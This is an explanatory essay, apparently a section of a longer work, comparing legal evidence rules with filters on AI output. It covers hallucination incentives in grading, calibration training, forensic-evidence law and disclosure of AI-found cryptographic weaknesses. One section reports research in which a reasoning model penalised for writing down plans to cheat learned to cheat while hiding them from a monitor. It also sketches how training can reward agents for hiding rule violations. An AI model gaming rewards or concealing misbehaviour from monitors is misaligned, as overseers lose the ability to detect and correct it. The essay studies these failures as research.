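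Suppose 100 men with criminal records stand trial and 90 of them are guilty. A jury that convicts every man with a record will be right 90 times. A jury that never hears about the records might convict 80% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent, and so be right 80 times. Now suppose the sentence is five years. A man with a record who expects to stand trial either way faces five years from the first jury whether or not he commits the crime. He faces an average of four years from the second jury if he commits it and one if he does not. The less accurate jury therefore gives him a stronger reason to obey the law.

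The example exaggerates the effect, because committing a crime also makes a trial more likely. Letting juries hear about past crimes may also discourage people from committing a first one. And a rule of evidence can affect someone's decision to commit a crime only if he can predict what a jury will hear. Lester and colleagues therefore think Sanchirico's theory explains fixed rules better than it explains Rule 403, which lets each judge decide what to exclude.

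### When a party chooses what to show

Bull and Watson (2017), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, defend some of the same rules for a different reason. The jurors in their model reason perfectly well but have to guess why a party chose to present a piece of evidence.

In their example, a security video shows a man at a stadium 20 miles from a shop, 40 minutes before the shop is robbed. He could have driven there in time, so the video helps him only a little. Suppose such a video would exist for 50% of innocent defendants and 40% of guilty ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25 in favour of innocence. If the jury thinks that guilty defendants who have such a video always show it, and innocent ones show it only half the time, the ratio becomes 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63, and the video counts against him.

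The jury may also be wrong about who shows such videos. Suppose innocent men hold theirs back because they fear it will look like a prepared alibi, while guilty men show theirs. A jury that assumes the opposite will treat the video as a sign of innocence when only guilty men present it. Bull and Watson conclude that a court may do better to exclude such weak evidence. Strong evidence avoids this problem because it helps a defendant whatever the jury thinks of his motives, so everyone who has it will show it.

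They also find that a court should sometimes exclude a document offered alone but admit it together with a second one, if the two are convincing only as a pair. A similar rule would suit a model that runs an analysis ten times and reports one result. If the gate accepted only the full set of ten results, the reader would not have to guess how the model chose which one to report.

### Privileges

A privilege lets someone keep a confidential communication out of court, even if it would settle the case. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the family of a man killed by a police officer wanted the notes from the officer's counselling sessions after the shooting. The Supreme Court refused, citing privacy and also reasoning that people would say less in therapy if courts could demand such notes. Much of the evidence would then never exist, so courts would lose little by excluding it.

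Bentham rejected this reasoning for lawyers and their clients. He argued that an innocent client has nothing to fear from disclosure, and that it is better if a guilty one tells his lawyer less. But a client often does not know which facts help him. Someone charged with assault may hide that he struck first because he does not realise that a threat against him could justify it.

The argument from behaviour depends on people knowing about the privilege and speaking more freely because of it. *The Privilege Study* (Shuman and Weiner, 1982) found little sign that psychotherapy patients relied on a legal privilege when deciding what to say. They seemed to trust the therapist's professional ethics instead. This weakens the claim that exclusion loses no evidence, because some of the conversations would have taken place without the privilege. A privilege can still be justified as protecting the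 relationship itself, but a court must then accept some loss of accuracy.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A gate cannot deter an AI model with fixed weights. If the gate rejects a claim today, the model will be just as likely to make the same claim tomorrow. A gate can change behaviour only through the developer, who may fix the product, or through training, which adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training does not depend on foresight of the rule, because it applies the rule many thousands of times.

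Scoring rules can encourage false claims as well as discourage them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models encourages them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", so training it to score well on these tests favours guessing. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

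"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author of the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The remedy they propose is a penalty for wrong answers, which some school examinations have used. If *c* is the probability that an answer is correct and *p* is the penalty, the expected score for answering is

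*c* − (1 − *c*)*p*.

Answering has an expected score above zero only if the model's confidence *c* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. This threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 points and 90% with a penalty of 9.

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test. It knows 60 of the answers and is 30% sure of each of the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it will get about 12 right and 28 wrong.

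| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it always answers | Score if it answers only what it knows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 60 |
| 1 point | 44 | 60 |
| 3 points | −12 | 60 |

Without a penalty, the model that makes 28 false claims ranks above the one that makes none.

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. A medical application might call for 90% confidence and a brainstorming tool for much less, and a model given the penalty can adjust to either. They also want the leading tests changed in this way, because a separate test for false claims will have little influence while every other test rewards guessing.

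Penalties cannot remove a model's ignorance. Kalai and colleagues show that a model will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if its training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. A penalty can only teach the model to say "I don't know" more often, and for that the model needs some internal sign that it is likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have such a sign, at least for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

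### Does changing the score reduce false claims?

A comparison that OpenAI published alongside the paper shows that scoring by accuracy alone can hide a large difference in wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show what caused the drop in wrong answers.

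Training experiments test the cause more directly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a false answer. They report 28.9% fewer false answers than with training that rewarded only correctness. This is good evidence that the incentive matters, because they changed the reward but started from the same models.

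Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence with each answer. They subtracted from its reward the square of the gap between that confidence and the outcome, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the model loses an average of 0.21 points by stating 30% and 0.57 by stating 90%, so it does best by reporting the true figure. The stated confidence became much more accurate, and the model answered as many questions correctly as before. Ordinary right-or-wrong training made confidence less accurate. The method gives a gate a more useful number for deciding which claims to withhold, though it does not stop the model from making false ones.

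These experiments changed the reward during training. Kalai and colleagues make the broader prediction that developers will train more cautious models once the leading tests penalise wrong answers. Whether they do depends on whether they care about the new scores as much as they did about the old ones.

### Training a model against a check

A model trained to pass a check may learn to satisfy the check instead of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a common case in which people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, so training on their ratings can reward a confident, made-up answer more than an admission of ignorance. Even without such training, two of the models in Gupta's test of VerityGate responded to its error messages partly by writing less.

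Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found something close to dropsy testimony. They had one model read another's written reasoning on programming tasks, and it often caught the second model planning to cheat. When they penalised the second model for such plans, it learned to cheat without writing its plans down. For this reason, they recommend against training directly on the reasoning. This amounts to a kind of privilege, because the developer gives up the chance to punish what the reasoning reveals in order to keep it informative.

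A developer might also copy the rule on illegal searches and reject a correct result because an AI agent broke a rule to get it, for example by opening a file it had no permission to read. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time if it follows the rules and 80% of the time if it breaks them, and the developer gives one point for each success but none if it detects a violation. Breaking the rules still earns more points on average unless the developer detects at least 37.5% of violations. If the developer also deducts a point for each detected violation, the required rate falls to about 17%. In either case, training rewards whatever makes violations harder to detect, so the detection rate may fall as training continues.

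As a precaution, developers can keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure the finished model. A model can't have learned to satisfy a check that never affected its reward, but developers will gradually weaken this protection if they keep choosing whichever version scores best on these checks.

### Correct findings that are dangerous to publish

Some findings are dangerous because they are correct. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access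 to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

They did publish the part that most people need, which is that a weakness exists. Everyone who runs an affected system now has a reason to move to the newer standards, and the companies plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. Attackers also learn that the weakness exists, but not how to exploit it.

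Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them let other researchers study them without helping attackers break into anything.

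A reliability gate would not help decide which of these findings to release, and could make matters worse. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack that runs in a few hours is extremely easy to verify. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtle improvement to an existing attack is much harder to check. The attacks that pass a reliability test most easily are therefore often the ones that would do the most damage, and the code that proves an attack works can also be used to carry it out.

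### Withholding results or slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts the case for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that others may find. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard in her field, and Anthropic and OpenAI cite it in their statement. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), written for a technology policy think tank, also argues that limiting the search for weaknesses would leave users more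 exposed.

The argument about rivals is strongest when they are close behind. Suppose everyone can replace the weak cryptography in one year. If a rival would need three years to find the flaw, keeping the method secret protects people until the replacement is finished. If the rival would need only six months, the secrecy would end too early, and an early warning is more useful.

Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and research also leaves out theft. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some US intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. A spy can steal an unpublished result, so withholding publication gives less protection than not doing the research. This is the best argument for a pause, but it works only if the rival could not soon make the discovery independently. Better security at the laboratories would reduce the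 danger and keep the early warning.

It is unclear how far the government went. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, and some may not have done so. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was considering restrictions. The agency has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

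### Who should oversee a gate on dangerous findings

A reliability gate protects a particular reader from a false claim, so showing that the claim is true is enough to justify releasing it. Truth is not enough when the gate is meant to protect third parties from what any reader might do with a dangerous finding. Whoever withholds the finding has to estimate who could use it, how much harm they could cause and how soon others will fix the weakness. The decision to withhold should also have a review date, because its justification expires, whereas a false claim stays false. An attack on a system that everyone has replaced is mostly of historical interest, though it could still be used on old messages that someone has intercepted and stored.

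The two gates also need different overseers. Outsiders can correct a reliability gate by examining the claims it blocked, as mathematicians can with a disputed proof. They cannot examine a secret attack, because the gate is meant to keep it from them. The public has to rely on the few people with access, all of whom currently have other interests. A company may want to avoid embarrassment or protect a product launch. The NSA has rare expertise, but it breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may benefit if a weakness stays secret and unrepaired. VandeHei writes that the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

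*United States v. Reynolds* (1953) shows the risk of a court accepting a claim of danger without checking it. After three civilians died in a military plane crash, their widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report without requiring a judge to read it. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about secret equipment but described failures in the aircraft's maintenance.

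An overseer with access to the finding and no stake in keeping it secret could have caught this. The US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process is a partial model. In it, several agencies decide together whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work. The NSA has a large role in that process too, so a panel that gates AI findings would need members from outside the intelligence agencies, including cryptographers who can judge how quickly others might repeat the discovery.

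The developer should also record whether a claim was blocked because it failed an accuracy test or because it was too dangerous to release. If one program makes both decisions and logs only that it blocked the claim, a company could hide an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous, and even an overseer with full access to the log could not tell which reason applied.

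## How filtering changes trust in what gets through

A gate can change how carefully a reader examines the claims that pass it. In the earlier example of a judge who screened 100 expert opinions, jurors were assumed to treat the admitted opinions as they would have without a judge. If jurors instead take admission as a sign of quality, they will believe some bad opinions they would otherwise have rejected, and the screening will prevent fewer mistakes than the judge's error rates suggest.

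### The gatekeeper effect

N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks of Arizona State University looked for this change in two experiments published in 2009. Participants read expert scientific evidence, either in a trial summary or outside any courtroom context. The experiments also varied the quality of the evidence, the credibility of the expert, and whether participants learned that the judge had evaluated the evidence.

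In a study by Schweitzer and Saks, participants criticised evidence less and found it more persuasive when they read it as part of a trial. Telling them that the judge had evaluated it made no further difference. Schweitzer and Saks inferred that people already assume judges screen evidence, and called the extra trust a gatekeeper effect. They argue that a judge who admits weak evidence gives it credibility it does not deserve.

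The lack of any further difference also fits another explanation. A trial has oaths, opposing lawyers and serious consequences, and any of these could make evidence seem better to someone who never thinks about the judge's screening. According to *Can 'gatekeeper effect' bolster weak opinions?* (2009), a blog post about the study, a key predictor of participants' trust was whether they thought a judge had found the evidence acceptable. This favours Schweitzer and Saks's explanation, but someone impressed by the evidence may assume for that reason that a judge approved it. Telling some participants that nobody had screened the evidence would be a more decisive test. The participants were also undergraduates, who may not respond as actual jurors would.

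Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, describe a case in which jurors believed invalid evidence that a court had admitted. Cameron Todd Willingham stood trial for murder after his children died in a fire. The prosecution's experts testified that "arson indicators" proved someone had set the fire deliberately. Nobody had tested whether these indicators could distinguish arson from an accident, but the court admitted the testimony and the jury convicted him. A month later, the leading organisation of fire investigators published test results showing that the indicators could not. During twelve years of appeals, nobody asked a court to reconsider the testimony, and the state executed Willingham in 2004. The jurors may have trusted the testimony partly because the judge allowed it, but they might have believed confident fire experts anyway.

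Jurors are right to put extra trust in admitted evidence if the judge admits sound evidence more often than unsound evidence. That trust is misplaced if her decisions don't depend on whether the evidence is sound, as with the judges in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment. Even with a good judge, jurors can go wrong if trusting her leads them to drop a useful check of their own.

### When the reader stops checking

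Suppose a model produces 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true. A reader working alone accepts 95% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones, so she accepts 80 false claims and rejects 40 true ones. A developer then adds a gate that passes 95% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, which lets through 760 true claims and 60 false ones.

If the reader checks the claims the gate passes as carefully as before, and her errors are independent of the gate's, she will accept 40% of the 60 false ones, or 24. If she accepts everything the gate passes, she will accept all 60.

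| | Wrong claims accepted | True claims lost | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Gate passes 30% of false claims, reader keeps checking | 24 | 78 | 102 |
| Gate passes 30% of false claims, reader stops checking | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Gate passes 45% of false claims, reader keeps checking | 36 | 78 | 114 |
| Gate passes 45% of false claims, reader stops checking | 90 | 40 | 130 |

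The weaker gate, which passes 45% of false claims, cuts the number of wrong claims from 80 to 36 if the reader keeps checking. If she stops checking, the number rises to 90, which is worse than having no gate.

Most readers will probably become less careful without giving up entirely. Let *g* be the share of false claims that the gate passes, *r* the share that the reader accepts when she works alone, and *s* the share that she accepts of those that get past the gate. The gate reduces the number of wrong claims she accepts only if

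*g* × *s* < *r*.

With *g* = 0.30 and *r* = 0.40, this holds however careless she becomes, because *s* cannot exceed 1. With *g* = 0.45, it holds only while *s* is below about 0.89. A developer can therefore rule out this kind of harm by building a gate that catches more false claims than the reader would catch alone.

With the better gate, a reader who keeps checking rejects another 36 wrong claims but also another 38 true ones. If both errors matter equally, she does slightly better by trusting the gate, and she saves herself the work. She should keep checking if accepting a wrong claim does noticeably more harm than missing a true one.

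Readers who accept 60 wrong claims may still be checking, because all 60 may be among the 80 that would have fooled them anyway. To find out, the developer could show those 60 to similar readers who do not know that a gate approved the claims. If these readers reject many of them, trust in the gate is the problem. If they accept nearly all of them, warning people not to rely on the gate will achieve little, and the developer needs a gate that catches different errors.

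### Why unmarked claims can seem truer

Some gates label doubtful claims instead of blocking them. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that warnings on some false headlines can make people more likely to believe headlines without a warning.

Even a reader who reasons correctly can draw this inference. Suppose she thinks a headline is equally likely to be true or false, and that fact-checkers examine 75% of headlines, make no errors and mark the false ones. All the true headlines and a quarter of the false ones will then be unmarked, so the chance that an unmarked headline is true is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. If the fact-checkers examine only 10% of headlines, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. The reader makes a mistake only if she overestimates how many headlines they examine.

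If fact-checkers mark true headlines as well as false ones, a missing mark is no longer evidence that a headline is true. Fact-checkers who examine 75% of headlines would leave a quarter of the true ones and a quarter of the false ones unmarked. A reader who thought a headline had a 50% chance of being true should therefore still think so after seeing that it is unmarked.

Pennycook and colleagues tested these predictions in two experiments. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines. Some saw half of the false headlines marked "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a warning Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. The warning lowered a false headline's rating by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Headlines without the warning were rated about 0.01 higher than the same headlines in a group that saw no warnings. Both effects are tiny,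 perhaps because many participants did not notice or understand the warning.

In the second experiment, the mark was the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, which made it hard to miss. Pennycook and colleagues told 1,568 social media users that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the 32 headlines, then asked whether they would consider sharing each one. One group saw no marks, another saw only FALSE marks, and a third saw both FALSE and TRUE marks.

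| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No marks | FALSE marks only | FALSE and TRUE marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, marked FALSE | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unmarked | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unmarked | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, marked TRUE | – | – | 46.0% |

When people saw only FALSE marks, they became more willing to share the false headlines that fact-checkers had missed. Adding TRUE marks slightly reversed this effect. Participants' explanations fit the theory, since 38.3% of those who saw only FALSE marks thought the unmarked headlines had passed a check, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both kinds. But adding TRUE marks also made people less willing to share true headlines that were unmarked.

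A FALSE mark reduced the sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, while leaving a false headline unmarked increased it by 6.4 points. At these rates, fact-checkers must mark more than 6.4/(13.7 + 6.4), or about 32%, of false headlines to reduce their total sharing. This estimate is rough. The real threshold may be lower, since people who know that fact-checkers examine few headlines have less reason to trust an unmarked one. The participants also made hypothetical choices, although such answers correlate with how often people actually share headlines on Twitter.

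AI gates can create the same ambiguity. In Gupta's test, VerityGate passed a sentence about "general purchases" because the model had listed nothing for the program to check. If VerityGate displayed failed claims with a warning instead of dropping them, a user could easily mistake this unmarked sentence for a verified one.

### Guessing at what the gate withheld

A reader who knows that a gate has blocked something may try to guess what it was. Many jurors know that courts exclude evidence from illegal searches, so a juror who hears a weak case may suspect that the judge excluded the strongest evidence.

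Suppose the evidence in court would make a juror 60% sure that a defendant is guilty. Imagine 100 suspects with this much evidence against them, 60 of them guilty and 40 innocent. The police also found drugs on 12 of the guilty suspects in illegal searches, and no court will admit the drugs. If prosecutors take all 12 of these suspects to trial but only a quarter of the other 88, the defendants will include 24 guilty people and 10 innocent ones. A juror who knows all this should be about 71% sure of guilt, although she has seen no additional evidence. Her knowledge of the rule hurts an innocent defendant, even though the police found nothing on him for a court to exclude.

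The size of this effect depends on how prosecutors choose their cases. If they took a quarter of each kind of case to trial, the juror would have no reason to move from 60%. Judges generally tell jurors not to speculate about evidence they have not seen, but jurors probably follow this instruction as imperfectly as they follow instructions to disregard evidence they have seen.

A reader can also guess wrongly whether the missing information was good or bad. In the earlier tenancy example, the gate withheld a caveat that favoured the applicant. A landlord who learned only that the gate had withheld something about the applicant might well assume it was bad.

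### When people know an AI has held back its answer

Some AI systems withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong and leave those decisions to a person, a practice called selective prediction. Developers have mostly simulated its performance by collecting people's decisions and the AI's predictions separately, then calculating how well the combination would do. This method assumes that people who know the AI has withheld a prediction will decide as they would have without any AI.

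Bondi and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), using data from wildlife conservation. They found that the wording of the message about the AI's decision to defer significantly affected people's accuracy. People did considerably better when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. This suggests that developers can safely tell people that an answer was withheld, at least in a task with one answer to withhold.

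Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied a harder situation, in which an AI withholds some of its predictions about a patient and shows the rest. They gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease commonly cause it. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each needs a different treatment.

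Each clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw every AI prediction, including the wrong ones. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. Because Jabbour and colleagues already knew the right diagnoses, they could make the gate far more accurate than a real one would be. About 89% of the predictions it withheld were wrong.

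The following results cover only the predictions that this gate selected for withholding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the AI from causing unneeded treatment. But clinicians missed needed treatments about as often as those who saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than when they worked without AI. A simulation would have predicted a missed-treatment rate of 31%, but the experiment found 42%. Jabbour and colleagues note that in this illness, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

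The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, so the evidence is stronger for a change in the kind of error than for a general decline. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison with them. Random assignment protects only the comparison between the two groups that used AI.

Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the AI had found no disease. To prevent this, Jabbour and colleagues had required everyone in the group with withheld predictions to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". This evidently did not solve the problem. Clinicians may have ticked the box without absorbing the message, or the problem may have had another cause, such as the visible predictions drawing their attention. A clinician who sees a prediction that heart failure is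 likely, and no prediction for pneumonia, may settle on heart failure and stop looking. This would also explain the difference from the conservation study, in which people saw either the whole prediction or none of it.

Experience with decision-support tools may help clinicians miss fewer treatments when they use AI. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points over the rate without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

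### What to tell the reader

A developer could try to avoid excess trust by not advertising that a claim has passed a check. American lawyers have debated a similar idea. Some ask the judge to declare a witness an expert in front of the jury. The trial-advocacy teacher Irving Younger recommended this because it lends the witness some of the judge's authority. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Judicial Vouching* (2016) calls the practice misleading, because the judge has decided only that the witness meets the minimum requirements to give an opinion. It says judges should make such rulings without declaring the witness an expert to the jury.

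If Schweitzer and Saks are right that people assume a judge has screened the evidence even when no one tells them so, staying silent about screening may not help much. Users of an AI product may similarly assume that its developer checks the answers. If so, a developer who says nothing about its checks leaves users to overestimate them.

Another option is to disclose the gate's error rate to the reader as the share of passed claims that are false. The more obvious figure, the share of false claims that pass, would mislead her. In the example of 1,000 claims, the better gate passes 30% of false claims, but only 60 of the 820 claims that reach her are false, or about 7%. The 7% depends on the model as well as the gate. If only half of the model's claims were true, the same gate would pass 475 true claims and 150 false ones, and 24% of what she read would be false. A developer who changes the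 model therefore has to measure the figure again.

Hans and Saks note that people adjust too little for a laboratory's error rate when they interpret a forensic test. They repeat advice from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues to give counts instead of conditional probabilities. A developer following this advice would write that about 7 of every 100 approved claims are false.

Admitting that a method can fail does not always make people more cautious. In *Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2016), mock jurors watched realistic trial videos and deliberated in groups. In some versions, the forensic expert conceded that examiners sometimes make mistakes. This lowered confidence in bite-mark evidence but somewhat raised it for fingerprints. Schweitzer thinks the difference comes from what people already believed about each technique. Whether the technique had been scientifically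 tested had no overall effect on jurors in either of the two experiments that varied this. The experiments did not test the effect of disclosing a numerical error rate, but they give developers a reason to try a disclosure on real users before relying on it.

The choice of words may matter more. In another of Schweitzer's experiments, jurors were over three times as likely to convict when the expert was certain that the defendant had left the mark as when the expert called the mark "consistent" with him. Readers might similarly put less trust in a conclusion labeled "matches the supplied data" than in one labeled "verified". The first label would also be more accurate for a program like VerityGate, which never checks whether the data are right.

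Pennycook and colleagues' experiment most directly supports showing readers what a gate has not checked. A developer could label every claim as passed, failed or unchecked. Readers would then have less reason to mistake an unchecked claim for an approved one, though they might also discount unchecked claims that are true. The labels would not solve the problem in Jabbour and colleagues' study, where clinicians knew which predictions the AI had withheld and still missed treatments. Asking clinicians to record their own answers first, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, might keep the visible predictions from determining what they consider, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this.

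Labels describe the check but not what might be wrong with a particular claim. In *Individual versus group decision making*, a cross-examination that exposed the flaws in a weak expert's study made mock jurors better at distinguishing strong scientific evidence from weak. It worked partly by making their deliberations more productive, which may explain why some earlier experiments without deliberation found no benefit. An AI system could attach the best objection it can find to each important approved claim, such as a study's lack of a control group. This would give the reader something specific to check, but only if the objections are sound, so they would need to be checked before being attached.

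## Who bears the errors of a filter

A gate's overall error rate does not show who suffers from its mistakes. Rule 702 has the same wording for every party in federal court, but excluding an expert under it can harm one side much more than the other. Someone who blames a drug for an injury normally needs an expert to prove that the drug can cause it, and will usually lose without a trial if the judge excludes that expert. If the judge excludes the drug maker's expert, the company can still argue that the plaintiff has not proved the case.

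American courts seem to have applied *Daubert* strictly to civil plaintiffs and leniently to prosecutors, although both have to prove their case and a strict rule should be equally dangerous to both. The counts of rulings that suggest this difference are easy to misread.

### Challenges in civil cases

RAND's *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2001), by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill, draws on 399 opinions by trial judges. According to Science News' *Benched Science*, challenges to expert evidence rose from about 20 a year in the early 1980s to nearly 150 a year by the late 1990s, while the number of cases grew by only 30%. After *Daubert*, judges found a larger share of the evidence unreliable and excluded a larger share, but both shares later fell. Badertscher's *Judges exclude expert testimony* (2002) reports that Dixon and Gill concluded the parties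 had responded by offering better evidence.

The later fall has other possible explanations. Suppose lawyers challenge 15 experts and judges exclude the 10 weak ones, so 67% of challenges succeed. If lawyers then challenge all 30 experts and judges exclude the same 10, the success rate drops to 33%, although no expert has improved. The law professor Margaret Berger told Science News that defendants were doing roughly this, because they had every reason to challenge almost all of a plaintiff's experts. Dixon said it was unclear whether the tighter standards had made trials better.

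*Judicial Treatment of Daubert Motions* (Cooper, 2015) examined 2,127 later challenges in federal civil cases. Defendants won at least part of what they asked for 50% of the time, and plaintiffs 40%. Because defendants also brought 71% of the challenges, judges excluded or limited about three plaintiffs' experts for every defendant's expert. Cooper left out cases that settled before a ruling, and no sample of rulings can include the injured people whom lawyers turned away because an expert would cost too much to defend.

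### Civil and criminal cases compared

In *Navigating Expert Reliability*, Risinger (2000) compared civil and criminal opinions that cited *Daubert* between July 1993 and August 1999. He read all the criminal opinions, and an assistant examined a random half of the federal civil ones.

| Whose expert the other side opposed | Opponent won in federal appeals courts | Opponent won in federal trial courts |
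|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | 9% (6 of 67) | 8% (1 of 12) |
| Criminal defendant | 81% (44 of 54) | 67% (28 of 42) |
| Civil plaintiff | Nearly two thirds | Nearly two thirds |
| Civil defendant | Slightly over half | Under half |

The prosecution's six losses on appeal overstate the risk it faced. In three, the court found the error harmless and upheld the conviction, and only one reversal was based on the unreliability of the method, a portable breath test. Outcomes were less lopsided in state courts, where opponents won about 24% of challenges to prosecution experts and 40% of challenges to civil plaintiffs' experts.

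Risinger feared that the law would end up protecting companies' money from bad expertise but not criminal defendants' liberty. This would reverse the law's usual priorities, since a conviction requires much stronger proof than an award of damages.

In the criminal appeals that Groscup and colleagues studied, trial judges had admitted 95.8% of the prosecution's experts and 7.8% of the defendants'. These figures are weak evidence of bias, however, because defendants had brought nearly all of the appeals. A convicted defendant will appeal when the judge admitted a prosecution expert or excluded a defence expert, but has no reason to complain about the opposite rulings. Prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal. So even if trial judges treated both sides alike and admitted 90% of all experts, appeals courts would see only the admitted prosecution experts and the excluded defence experts. Their opinions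 would show admission rates of 100% for the prosecution and 0% for the defence.

The trial court figures avoid this problem, but they include only 12 challenges to prosecution experts. The two sides may also offer different kinds of expertise. In Groscup and colleagues' sample, the most common topic was police procedure, such as an officer's account of how drug dealers work. A judge could reasonably admit most of that testimony and still exclude a new theory about a chemical and a rare disease. Risinger accepts that his counts alone do not establish a double standard.

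Better evidence would come from a method that prosecutors often use and that researchers have tested outside court. If the method fails the tests and judges admit it anyway, the leniency is a mistake.

### Forensic methods that courts kept admitting

Bite-mark comparison is the clearest example. A forensic dentist compares an injury on a victim's skin with a mould of a suspect's teeth and gives an opinion on whether the teeth made the mark. In 1992, an Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder after a dentist testified that his teeth matched a bite on the victim. Krone spent about ten years in prison, some of it on death row, before DNA evidence implicated another man.

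In 2009, a committee of the National Academies reviewed the forensic sciences and concluded that, apart from DNA analysis, no method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or source with high certainty. It found no good evidence that examiners could identify one person from a bite mark. Skin stretches, swells and heals, so even a distinctive set of teeth may not leave a distinctive mark.

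The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) applied a more specific test in 2016. It asked whether researchers had given examiners many samples whose true source the researchers knew, and counted the false matches. Its conclusions differed by method:

- Bite marks failed, and the council thought the prospects of making the method valid were poor. In one study, certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries. They agreed unanimously in only 4 cases on whether there was enough evidence to say if the injury was a human bite.
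- Fingerprint comparison passed, but with a higher error rate than many jurors would expect. Allowing for chance, the false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another.
- Firearms examination, which links a bullet or cartridge case to a particular gun, fell short because only one study had a suitable design. That study's false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 46.

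The National District Attorneys Association disputed the test, arguing that methods based on an examiner's experience do not count as science and need no validation studies, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025). The council replied that nobody had explained how else to find out whether such a method works. Having a second examiner repeat the comparison is not enough, because two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

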